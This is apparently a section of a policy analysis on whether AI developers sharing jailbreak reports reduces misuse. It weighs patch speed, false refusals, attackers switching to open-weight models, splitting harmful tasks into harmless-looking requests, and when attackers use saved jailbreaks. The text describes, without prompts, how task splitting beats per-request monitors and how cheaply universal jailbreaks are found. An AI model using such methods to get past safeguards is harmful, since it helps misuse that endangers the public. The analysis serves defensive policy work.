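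This supports sharing a description of a technique along with evidence that it works. It is weaker evidence that the resulting patch stops variants, because Anthropic reported how often the patch blocked the technique in Amazon's report but not how it performed against people trying to modify that technique. The case was also unusually favourable because Anthropic already had a large safeguards team and a cyber classifier to improve, and it couldn't sell the model until the government was satisfied.

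Anthropic did not say how many more harmless coding and debugging requests the new classifier flags. It lists debugging, fixing known flaws and analysing malicious software among the uses that its cyber classifiers are not supposed to block. False alarms therefore often affect programmers and defenders. Their flagged requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8, so they still get an answer, but of lower quality.

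Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says some false alarms are inevitable. Better figures are available for biology than for coding. When the company retrained its classifier on variants of the earlier half of the testers' prompts, the share of harmless but difficult biology questions it blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The questions came from an advanced science test, so they resemble dangerous requests far more than most users' questions do. Anthropic thought that training on more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably undo the increase.

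By contrast, Peng and colleagues' best defence hardly increased refusals of ordinary questions to a chatbot. They acknowledged that this was partly because they trained the classifier on harmless questions from the same collection they used to test it. A developer that tests a patch only on everyday conversation could easily miss that it makes the model refuse biologists' harmless questions.

Even a low false alarm rate matters because harmless requests vastly outnumber jailbreaks. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are jailbreaks. A classifier that catches 99.7% of jailbreaks and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests would stop nearly all of the jailbreaks, but it would also block about 1,000 harmless requests. If it wrongly blocked 1% of harmless requests, that number would rise to about 10,000.

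The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm a jailbreak could do. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company knowingly accepted many false alarms in biology because misuse there could be catastrophic and strict safeguards let it release the model to everyone else. The same strictness would make little sense for a jailbreak that helps people write spam.

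Better designs can offset some of the false refusals and extra computing that patches cause. Anthropic's newer system screens all traffic with a probe that needs little computing and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which reads both sides of the conversation. It refuses far fewer harmless requests than the company's earlier system and adds only about 1% to the cost of running the model. A developer without a similar system would need more computing for each patch and lose more customers.

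### Whether fixes take days or years

These experiments are relevant to a dispute about fixing jailbreaks. Google says that fixing them takes long-term work, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of them.

Each side is right about a different task. Removing the underlying weakness from a model is slow, and nobody knows how to do it reliably. Putting a classifier in front of the model to recognise attempts to exploit the weakness can be done in days, and the experiments support Barton-Cooper and Gleave on how well that can work. Anthropic expects to fix many jailbreaks within 1 to 10 days by adjusting its classifiers, but allows weeks to months for sophisticated attacks that expose a basic flaw and require a new kind of defence.

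Google's argument is therefore a reason to keep doing long-term research, but a poor reason to turn down reports in the meantime. SpaceXAI, for example, made quick but partial progress. FAR.AI's expert-guided attacks included ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. SpaceXAI could evidently improve one area within a single release, but either didn't try or didn't succeed in the others.

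Very little is known about how long fixes take. Anthropic's figure of 1 to 10 days is a planning estimate. The Fable 5 patch took at most 18 days, the time from the government's order to the announcement that the model would return. That period also included reviewing the evidence and negotiating with officials, so the technical work may have taken much less time. No developer publishes the time from report to fix for each jailbreak.

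Whether a fix comes soon enough depends on how long the attacker needs. Anthropic designed its safeguards mainly to stop people without much expertise from building a biological weapon. Such a person would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months. In 2025 the company expected its protected models to have a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak on no more than one day in every five to ten. At that rate, someone who needed help on 30 separate days would have a working public jailbreak on at most three to six of them.

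That would be a serious obstacle for someone who needs advice as unexpected problems arise in the laboratory, but a smaller one for someone who saved up questions and asked them all while a jailbreak worked. Anthropic acknowledges that a novice might get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without further help. A fraudster who wants one batch of convincing messages, or a hacker who wants one piece of code, may be finished before any developer has read the report.

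A delay in patching a jailbreak can matter more than gaps in the patch's coverage. Suppose a jailbreak works 80% of the time on an unpatched model, as in the earlier illustration with four developers. Suppose also that attackers are equally likely to try it on any day over a 60-day period. A patch that arrives after ten days and cuts the jailbreak's success rate by 93.6%, the figure for altered attacks in *Rapid Response*, would lower the average success rate for the period to about 18%. About three quarters of the successful attacks would happen in the ten days before the patch. Making the patch perfect would lower the average to 13%, while installing the same imperfect patch after five days would lower it to 11%. Speed matters even more if most attackers try a new jailbreak as soon as it becomes public.

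If a rival developer privately reports a jailbreak before attackers find it, the recipient can spend ten days on a patch without anyone being harmed in the meantime. If the jailbreak is already circulating, some of the harm will have happened before the report arrives.

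## Whether blocked attackers move to weaker models

A patch protects only the model that has it, and an attacker blocked by one developer can switch to a competitor's model in seconds. The third premise of the case for sharing is that some blocked attackers do not get equally useful help elsewhere.

The objection to this premise is that an attacker needs only one model that is capable enough for the task and weakly defended. As long as one exists, patching the others only changes which model the attacker uses. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which introduces a test of how models handle dangerous biology questions, found the strongest safeguards on a handful of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. SecureBio warned that these safeguards offer little practical security if anyone can download a capable open-weight model that answers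 freely.

Weakly defended models exist. FAR.AI broke two leading hosted models for under $300 each, several capable developers are outside the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, and nobody can patch a downloaded copy of a model. The objection that blocked attackers will move to weaker models therefore depends on how many switch and how much worse the help they get is.

### How often attackers switch

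Nobody has counted how many blocked attackers move to weaker models. By October 2025 OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks that misused its models, and it gave three examples of attackers who seemed to use several companies' models. In one, a Russian influence operation had ChatGPT write prompts that were apparently meant for another company's video generator. In another, a Chinese-language group asked ChatGPT how to automate phishing (sending fraudulent emails) with DeepSeek, though OpenAI could not confirm that the group went ahead. Neither of these groups seems to have turned to another model because ChatGPT refused a request.

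OpenAI's remaining example could be displacement, since the A2Z actor started using Claude after OpenAI banned it. But Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) took this as a sign that the actor was using both tools, in which case the ban may not have caused the move.

The attempt to discredit Sanae Takaichi is a better example, because ChatGPT refused to help a user plan the campaign, which went ahead anyway. The user's reports described colleagues experimenting with DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese open-weight models, on their own computers. One account that used the campaign's hashtag labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, and OpenAI does not think its models made them. But the campaign may not have needed another model to do the planning that ChatGPT refused, because the user had already supplied the plan's six main elements and claimed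 to have 300 colleagues working on such operations in one province.

This case also shows why switching is hard to count. If the user had not come back with a progress report, OpenAI would have seen a refusal and no further messages, just as it would have if the user had given up.

Some attackers keep using the same model even when they have alternatives. In June 2026 OpenAI described two Chinese influence operations that used ChatGPT to write posts attacking American technology policy. Chinese open-weight models were freely available to them, and they had to disguise their location to use ChatGPT because OpenAI does not offer it in China. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident for one of the groups, which still relied on it for comments, images and code. OpenAI doesn't know why they chose an American model. They may have preferred its English or been used to it,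 but they evidently did not consider the free models equally good. Other attackers respond to a refusal by rewording the request to the same model, as the Russian-speaking malware developer did.

An attacker can also move to a weaker model from the same company. In the misuse cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, an attempt to copy Claude's abilities, involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. Fable 5's stricter safeguards may have driven attackers to the weaker models, but Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two months of the period, and the weaker models may have been sufficient for the attackers' purposes.

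One of the clearest examples of switching models after a refusal involves a defender. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test that went wrong. According to F5 Labs' *AI Insights August 2026* (2026), the leading hosted models refused to analyse the malicious code for Hugging Face. The company then analysed it with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. A criminal group with similar skills and hardware could presumably do the same.

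These cases show that a refusal does not usually stop determined people, but we can't estimate from them what share switch models. Developers could work together to get a better estimate. When one of them patches a known jailbreak, the others could check whether attempts to use it on their own models rise over the following days. That would still miss anyone who moved to an open-weight model.

### How capable the alternatives are

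Open-weight models are the hardest alternative to remove, so how far they lag behind the best closed models matters a lot. Researchers usually measure this lag as the number of months since the best closed models first performed as well as the best open-weight model does now.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 comparison by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months in cyber skills, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's summary page, *Open-weight models*, put the gap at 6 to 7 months in October 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as a model OpenAI had released six months earlier.

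| Who measured | What they measured | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated company networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
| Epoch AI | Cyber skills, combined index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| CAISI | Overall capability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| Epoch AI | Overall capability, average from January to May 2026 | The best at each date | 4 |

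A few months can make a large difference to what an attacker can do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, just before its developer released the weights. In one test, models had to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The most capable American models achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 never achieved it. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

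Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, and an attacker who can try ten times may need only one success. The simulated network was small and had nobody defending it. Epoch AI also reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

Whether a weaker model is capable enough depends on the task. A scammer who wants friendly messages in good English can get them from almost any model, and so loses nothing when the best ones are patched if he is willing to switch. Someone who wants a new attack on a well-maintained browser loses a lot by moving to a weaker model, at least for now. An open-weight model may be able to produce one in a few months, so against people who switch, a patch on the strongest models is best thought of as a delay.

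Price does little to discourage switching. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for the similarly capable Opus 4.5. The largest open-weight models need expensive computers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so most people would use it through a hosting company, which could monitor them and close their accounts. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the best models.

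### How well the alternatives are defended

Recent open-weight models do little to stop attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, although it may resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. That resistance does little to stop someone who runs the model privately and can remove its safeguards.

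Hosted models also vary widely in how easy they are to jailbreak. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 231 for an even chance of breaking the first model and about six for the second. In Gray Swan's separate tests of biological misuse, a single attempt has a 2.9% chance of working on GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Davies reported a similar spread in 2025, when his team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak some companies' latest models and about five hours for others.

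Having many models to attack does not guarantee success. Gray Swan counts 4,508 contestants in a jailbreaking contest, of whom only 1,179 ever broke a model. Some of the rest probably made only a few attempts, but about three quarters of the people who had chosen to enter still failed to break any of the roughly two dozen models. Attackers who only copy what others have published would probably do no better, unless somebody gave them a working prompt.

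A wider sharing agreement could stop attackers from moving to a weak hosted model, because its developer can install a patch. This is why the last developer to join mattered most in the earlier example with four developers. If every hosted model were well defended, attackers who kept looking would end up with open-weight models, which they can run without the patch. Sharing can deny them roughly the extra help that the best hosted models give over open-weight ones, which is equivalent to a few months of progress.

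### Tasks split across models and accounts

An attacker can also do without a jailbreak by splitting a harmful task into parts that look innocent. Before a man blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, he asked ChatGPT about the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, questions that many people have harmless reasons to ask.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much this helps an attacker. Most safety tests are too easy for the purpose because a weak model with no safeguards can already answer the questions. The researchers therefore generated thousands of new biology questions and kept 50 that weak models got wrong, well-defended models refused, and capable models without such strict refusal training could answer.

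They then gave the attacker two models, a weak one that refuses nothing and a strong one with safeguards. The weak model divides each question into harmless-looking parts, the strong model answers them, and the weak model puts together a final answer. The researchers defined the benefit to the attacker as

misuse uplift = success rate using the strong model − success rate using the weak model alone

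Uplift is the difference between what an attacker can do with the strong model and with the weak one. It also helps in judging displacement, because it is the most that perfect safeguards on the strong model could take away from an attacker who can switch to the weak one. For an easy task, uplift is close to zero, so even patching every jailbreak in the strong model would barely limit that attacker.

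GPT-5 answered only 1.3% of these questions correctly when the researchers asked directly. The best of four conventional jailbreak methods raised that to 18.7%, and splitting the questions raised it to 50.6%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused far less, conventional jailbreaks did slightly better than splitting, at 88.7% compared with 82%. Splitting therefore seems most attractive where conventional jailbreaks work worst, so better patches may push skilled attackers towards it. Developers have since replaced all the models in the experiment, and answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than carrying out a biological attack.

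Harmful tasks split across several requests are hard to detect one request at a time. Brown and colleagues scored each monitor by how often it rated a random harmful item as more suspicious than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A standard classifier scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks but only 0.60 on split tasks. Training on examples of each raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

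The researchers then built a monitor that keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from a user's whole history and has a model judge them together. This raised the score from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small model as the judge, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger one. Attackers who hid their requests among many harmless ones could still increase false alarms considerably.

Even this monitor has to link requests that come from the same person. In October 2025 OpenAI described a group of Korean-speaking malware developers who used separate accounts for separate jobs, such as browser extensions or private networks. OpenAI connected the accounts because it could see all of them. If the group had spread the same work over several companies, each company would have seen what looked like one programmer with an ordinary technical problem.

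Sharing jailbreak prompts does not prevent this, because none of the requests uses a jailbreak. Classifiers trained to block the individual requests would mostly block students, programmers and other honest users. Sharing information about the attackers is more likely to work. Companies that compare payment details, network addresses and patterns of work could discover that several ordinary-looking accounts belong to the same person. OpenAI already shares technical details from its malware investigations with industry partners.

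Sharing flagged users' names threatens privacy in a way that sharing prompts mostly does not. If one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and a monitor flags 80% of attackers and 1% of everyone else, a company that sent every flagged name to its competitors would expose about 125 innocent customers for each attacker it identified. Some of them might lose access to every major model without learning why. Stolen API keys make this worse because the account details belong to the victim.

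Sharing information does much less harm if a company does it only after a person has investigated and confirmed the misuse. But this also removes much of the benefit, because in the hardest cases no single company sees enough to confirm anything. A reasonable compromise would let investigators ask other companies about a specific suspect, with a record of each query and a way for users to correct mistakes.

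### What research on crime suggests

Criminologists have dealt with a similar objection for decades. If a town puts better locks and lighting on one street, burglars may move to the next one.

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. The evaluations included 574 checks for whether crime had moved, for example to another place, time or target. It had moved in 26% of the checks. In 27%, crime also fell where nobody had introduced the measure, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Thirteen of the evaluations had enough data to compare the size of the effects. In those, when crime moved to nearby areas, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction in the protected area.

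Later reviews of policing found similar results. *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) combined the results of 16 evaluations. Crime fell where the police concentrated their efforts, and on average it did not rise in the surrounding areas and may have fallen slightly.

The 26% figure is the share of checks that found any displacement, not the share of prevented crimes that happened elsewhere. Evaluators also look mainly at nearby streets, so they can miss an offender who goes across town or takes up a different crime. Even so, the research is good evidence against assuming that displacement is complete. Many crimes depend on a convenient opportunity, and some people who lose one don't look for another.

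People who copy a public prompt into whichever model they have open may well behave like this. The comparison with burglary is much weaker for anyone more determined, because changing models takes little effort. A burglar who moves to another neighbourhood has to travel, learn the streets and risk standing out as a stranger, while someone who changes models can paste the same request into another window, or have software do it, as the chikungunya platform did.

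Diffusion of benefits may also be rarer with AI. One explanation for the effect in burglary is that burglars don't know exactly where new patrols or cameras end, so they avoid a wider area than they need to. An attacker knows at once which model has refused, and can find out whether another will refuse by trying it. Sharing information about attackers could restore some of the uncertainty, because a person banned by one company wouldn't know which others had been warned. No one has tested whether this deters anyone.

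Some attackers do face obstacles when they switch models. They may need a new account and a way to pay for it, and a criminal business that has built its software around one model has to adapt and retest it. Making switching harder is worthwhile, but these obstacles are small compared with moving house or learning a new trade, so the figures from crime research should not be used to estimate how many AI attackers will give up.

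### Fewer incidents or a less severe worst case

If the most capable attackers move to other models, sharing jailbreaks can reduce the number of incidents without making the worst outcome much less likely. Suppose 1,000 people using copied jailbreaks each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and five expert teams each have a 1% chance. Together they have about a 5.0% chance of causing at least one. If sharing led to patches that stopped everyone using copied jailbreaks, but all five teams switched to something equally useful, the number of attackers would fall by 99.5%, while the chance of a catastrophe would fall only to 4.9%.

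Sharing jailbreaks can also prevent the most dangerous misuse even when most blocked attackers succeed with weaker models. Suppose shared patches push 100 persistent offenders onto open-weight models. Ninety-five of them want scam messages or simple malicious code, which the weaker models supply. The other five want attacks that only the strongest models can produce, so they fail. The number of successful attackers drops by just 5%, but the five most dangerous projects have stopped.

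How long those five remain stuck depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. In cybersecurity, a delay of 4 to 7 months is valuable if defenders use the strongest models to find and fix flaws before attackers can find them with weaker ones. The delay may help less in biology, where new vaccines and other defences often take years. AISI's figures cover only cyber skills, and the institute warns against applying them to other subjects. The gap could be longer or shorter for knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon, and misjudging it there would do the most harm.

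## Whether attackers find replacements or hold jailbreaks back

An attacker who loses a jailbreak can find another for the same model, or use one they have been saving. The fourth premise of the case for sharing is that they can't do this quickly. Whether that is true depends on how many jailbreaks remain after a patch, how much work it takes to find one, and whether skilled attackers keep some in reserve.

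### Whether patching uses up the supply

Nobody knows how many jailbreaks a given model has. Computer security researchers have argued for more than twenty years about the same question for software flaws, and they have data. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla took flaws from a US government index as it stood in May 2003, worked out when each had first appeared in released software, and checked whether people found fewer flaws in a program as it aged. There was no clear decline in programs such as Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. Even on assumptions chosen to favour a decline, it would take about two and a half years to use up half the flaws, and the data were also consistent with no decline at all.

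Ozment was more optimistic about the operating system OpenBSD in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. Later data showed that OpenBSD's supply of flaws did shrink, but the decline started later and was slower than Ozment had predicted.

Rescorla doubted that publishing flaws was worthwhile. Announcing a flaw lets attackers use it against everyone who is slow to install the fix, so publication reduces harm only if

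chance attackers find it anyway × (harm from secret use + harm after publication) > harm after publication

Much of this objection does not apply to hosted AI models, because a developer can patch a model for all its users at once and warn its rivals without telling the public. Rescorla acknowledges in a footnote that private fixing changes the calculation. But the doubt about supply still applies, because if a model has a great many jailbreaks, attackers can find others even when a patch works perfectly.

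Suppose a model has 1,000 jailbreaks, all equally hard to find. Patching the first 100 barely slows attackers, since finding a working jailbreak then takes only about 11% more searching. Once the developer has patched 900, finding one takes ten times as much searching as it did before any patches.

In FAR.AI's July 2026 test, a random search found 18 universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average cost of $278 each. If Google had blocked one of them, the average would have risen to about $294. A patch that blocked half of them would have doubled it to $556.

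Blocking half is plausible, because many of the attacks that worked were variations on the same idea. Attackers can write a practically endless number of prompts from a much smaller number of techniques, so a patch that covers one technique could noticeably reduce the attacks that still work.

New jailbreaks can also replace the ones developers fix. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, cite a study of web browsers in which people found more than 400 serious flaws in Firefox and more than 800 in Chrome within three years. New versions fix old flaws but introduce new ones. AI developers replace their models every few months, and each new model may have weaknesses that the previous one lacked.

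### How often two people find the same flaw

Sharing a jailbreak that attackers would never have found prevents no misuse. The benefit of sharing therefore depends partly on how often separate searchers find the same flaw, which security researchers call rediscovery. Nobody seems to have measured rediscovery for jailbreaks, but there are several estimates for software vulnerabilities.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart studied 207 flaws for which a private group built working attacks between 2002 and 2016. The group kept the flaws secret, and the researchers treat it as a stand-in for a government's hackers. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) instead counted how often two different parties reported the same flaw to a software developer. They also cite Ozment's earlier estimate, based on Microsoft bulletins that credited more than one finder.

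| Study | Flaws | Share that someone else also found |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft products, 2002–2004 | Just under 8% |
| Ablon | 207 that a skilled group kept secret | 0.87% within 90 days, 5.7% within a year, 40% over 14 years |
| Herr and colleagues | More than 2,600 reported to developers | 12.7% overall, from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android |

The differences make sense if some flaws are easier to find than others. Other people could probably find a flaw that somebody reports for a bounty, while a team with a government's skills finds flaws that most people miss. The secret flaws took 6.9 years on average to become public, although a quarter took less than about 18 months.

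Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that Ablon's figures show how often secret flaws became public, whereas the worry is how often a hostile group finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret. As a rough check, Herr and colleagues note that when hackers leaked some of the US National Security Agency's tools, somebody else had already found and used one of the five serious flaws in the leak. They warn against treating this as a reliable rate of 20%, and five flaws is a very small sample.

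If jailbreaks are like software vulnerabilities, sharing one that a hobbyist found will often protect against someone who was about to find it, while sharing one that took an expert team weeks to find will protect against very few people. The earlier comparison between leaks and independent discovery used invented chances of 20% and 1% that attackers would find a jailbreak on their own. Given the software figures, both seem realistic, with 20% fitting ordinary discoveries and 1% over a few months fitting those of an expert team.

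Rediscovery also tends to happen quickly. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for three years before two teams found it within days of each other. Discoveries may cluster like this because a new idea or tool leads several people to look in the same place. A jailbreak report that takes a month to reach other developers could therefore arrive too late in most of the cases where it would have helped.

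But rediscovery is weak evidence of how hard it is to find a different jailbreak. Suppose again that all jailbreaks are equally hard to find. If one in eight of the jailbreaks attackers find is already patched, which is close to the overall rate for software, they need to search only about 14% more to find one that works.

### What a new jailbreak costs

The most consistent evidence on the effort needed to jailbreak a model comes from the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers record how long they take to break each one. Davies calls time a rough measure, and it leaves out the testers' years of experience and the tools they have built. CNAS gives newer figures for two named models.

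| Model | What the testers wanted | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, 2025 or earlier | A universal jailbreak | About 10 minutes |
| Unnamed, released six months later | A universal jailbreak | More than 7 hours |
| One unnamed model | Help with biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Help with other kinds of harm | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | A universal jailbreak | Within 6 hours |
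| Fable 5, June 2026 | A jailbreak for a single exchange | Hours |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | The same jailbreak extended to long tasks by AI agents | Days |

The 10-minute result at the top came from a public attack that the team already knew, so the model's developer had left a published jailbreak unpatched. Sharing can clearly help developers remove such easy options. The two results for a single model show how much the strength of safeguards depends on the subject. Its developer had made biological jailbreaks take thirty times longer to find but had left its other safeguards easy to break.

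Davies attributes the improvement to companies' spending on safeguards. In a contest that the institute ran with Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to break. Replacement jailbreaks therefore won't become hard to find just because models become more capable.

Developers strengthened their safeguards between 2025 and 2026, but the testers still found a first jailbreak for each of the two named models within hours, as they had for the best-defended models of 2025. Extending the Fable 5 jailbreak to long tasks took days. Automated search has made jailbreaks easier to discover. The figures come from different models and tasks, so they can't establish a trend, but they show no sign that experts are running out of jailbreaks. Davies expects attacks to keep getting more complex as defences improve.

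How much having to find a replacement hinders an attacker depends on how search time compares with patching time. Suppose a developer takes five days to notice and patch each jailbreak, and an attacker starts looking for the next one only when the last stops working. If the search takes one day, the attacker has a working jailbreak 83% of the time. If it takes three weeks, the figure falls to 19%.

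Judging by the institute's times, its own testers are in the first position. Most other skilled people are in the second, based on Gleave's estimate that a determined expert would need weeks to break the strongest models. FAR.AI's random search is a better guide to what people with little skill could do. It found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but a replacement on Grok 4.5 cost $58.

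So the fourth premise largely fails for poorly defended models, whoever the attacker is. For well-defended models, it probably holds for attackers who rely on public material and fails for the few teams as skilled as the institute's.

### When attackers should use a saved jailbreak

An attacker who has found a good jailbreak also has to decide when to use it. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from July 2026, describes a simple model of this choice. A secret jailbreak becomes less likely to work over time, because developers improve their safeguards and other people may find and report it. But if it still works, it becomes more valuable, because newer AI models can do more for whoever jailbreaks them. Using it now could expose it, so the attacker may prefer to save it for a better AI model.

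Let Δ be the number of months the attacker waits. The half-life, h, is the number of months after which the jailbreak has a 50% chance of having stopped working. The capability doubling time, τ, is the number of months AI models take to become twice as capable. Then

chance the jailbreak still works = 2^(−Δ/h)

value if it works = 1 + Δ/τ

A jailbreak's value starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each doubling of capability. A jailbreak that would earn a criminal $100 today would earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. Multiplying the two expressions gives the expected value of waiting.

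Each extra month reduces the chance of success by the same percentage. It also adds the same amount to the value, but this is a smaller and smaller percentage of what the jailbreak is already worth. The attacker should wait until the two percentages are equal, which gives a best delay of

Δ* = max(0, h/ln 2 − τ)

where ln 2 is about 0.69. The essay uses a doubling time of 4.3 months, based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete.

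| Half-life | Best delay | Chance it still works | Value if it works | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 13.0 months | 47% | 4.0 | 1.90 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 2.0 | 1.22 |
| 3 months | Almost none | 99% | 1.0 | 1.00 |

If sharing cut a jailbreak's half-life from 12 months to 6, the attacker would strike more than eight months earlier, on a model about two doublings less capable, and would expect to gain 36% less. If the half-life were below about three months, the attacker would gain nothing by waiting.

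Sharing could then increase the number of attacks while reducing the harm they do. Suppose 100 attackers each hold one jailbreak and follow the formula. With a half-life of 12 months, 53 of them lose their jailbreaks while waiting. The other 47 succeed, with attacks worth about 190 units in total. If sharing cuts the half-life to 3 months, nearly all 100 succeed straight away, but their attacks are worth only about 100 units in total.

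If the worst attacks need a model that doesn't exist yet, it would be better for attackers to use their jailbreaks now than to save them. Early attacks also give developers a chance to notice the technique and block it before they release a more capable model. But misuse might rise for a few months when a sharing agreement starts, because people with saved jailbreaks would have a reason to use them before they stopped working.

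### How far the timing model can be trusted

These results assume that sharing greatly shortens the half-life. But if an attacker keeps a jailbreak secret, developers have nothing to share unless a tester finds it or something similar.

Sharing would have to expose half of all secret jailbreaks every year to cut their half-life from 12 months to 6. In Ablon's study, secret software flaws became public at 5.7% a year. If sharing exposed jailbreaks at that rate, their half-life would fall only to about 11.1 months, and the best delay would fall from 13.0 months to 11.7. Jailbreaks may well be exposed faster than software flaws, since one good patch can block many related prompts. Still, sharing would probably have much less effect on an expert team's best jailbreaks than on ordinary ones.

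The timing model also assumes that an attacker uses a jailbreak only once, but an attacker may be able to use one quietly for a long time. Axelrod and Iliev report that attacks using unknown software flaws lasted 312 days on average. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant, went undetected for 17 months.

Axelrod and Iliev's own model allows for repeated use. It separates a secret weapon's stealth, the chance that it survives another year if used, from its persistence, the chance that it survives if left unused. The stakes vary from year to year, and the owner has to decide how high they must be to justify using the weapon. In one example, the stakes are equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6, and an unused weapon has an 80% chance of surviving the year. The owner should use the weapon every year if it has a 70% chance of surviving use, but should wait until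 the stakes reach at least 3 if that chance is only 10%.

Sharing could make both unused and used jailbreaks less likely to keep working. When developers exchange jailbreaks that their testers have found, unused jailbreaks are less likely to survive, so attackers have reason to act sooner. When one developer catches a jailbreak in use and warns the rest, used jailbreaks are less likely to survive elsewhere, so attackers have reason to wait for something more important. Overall, sharing could lead attackers to act sooner or later. Both kinds of sharing make a jailbreak less valuable to its owner, so that part of the July essay's conclusion doesn't depend on a jailbreak being used only once.

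The essay acknowledges that value may not rise linearly. A scammer who wants friendly messages gains little from a better model, and so has little reason to wait. Axelrod and Iliev reach the same conclusion about criminals who exploit stolen credit card data. Because the stakes hardly change, these criminals should use what they have as soon and for as long as possible.

At the other extreme, the value of misuse might double each time capability doubles. An attacker should then keep waiting if the half-life is longer than the doubling time, and attack immediately if it is shorter. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, cutting the half-life from 12 months to 6 would not bring any attacks forward, but cutting it from 6 to 4 would bring all of them forward. Nobody can wait forever, but this shows how much the predicted delays depend on the assumption about value.

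Attackers also have little reason to hold back a jailbreak for a year if they can find another in a day. If better safeguards lengthen that search to several weeks, each jailbreak becomes more valuable to keep. If sharing jailbreaks across developers makes replacements harder to find, it could therefore encourage skilled attackers to save the ones they have, even though it also makes any single jailbreak less likely to last.

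### The effect of faster AI progress

The doubling time of 4.3 months comes from estimates that METR (2026) released in January. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is how long a human expert needs to do the task. From 2019 to 2025, the doubling time was about seven months, and METR warns that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

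The figure is hard to update in the same way because the best models now exceed the range the test can measure reliably. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

A newer estimate uses a combined index of benchmark scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Index scores and time horizons measure different things, so any conversion between them is rough.

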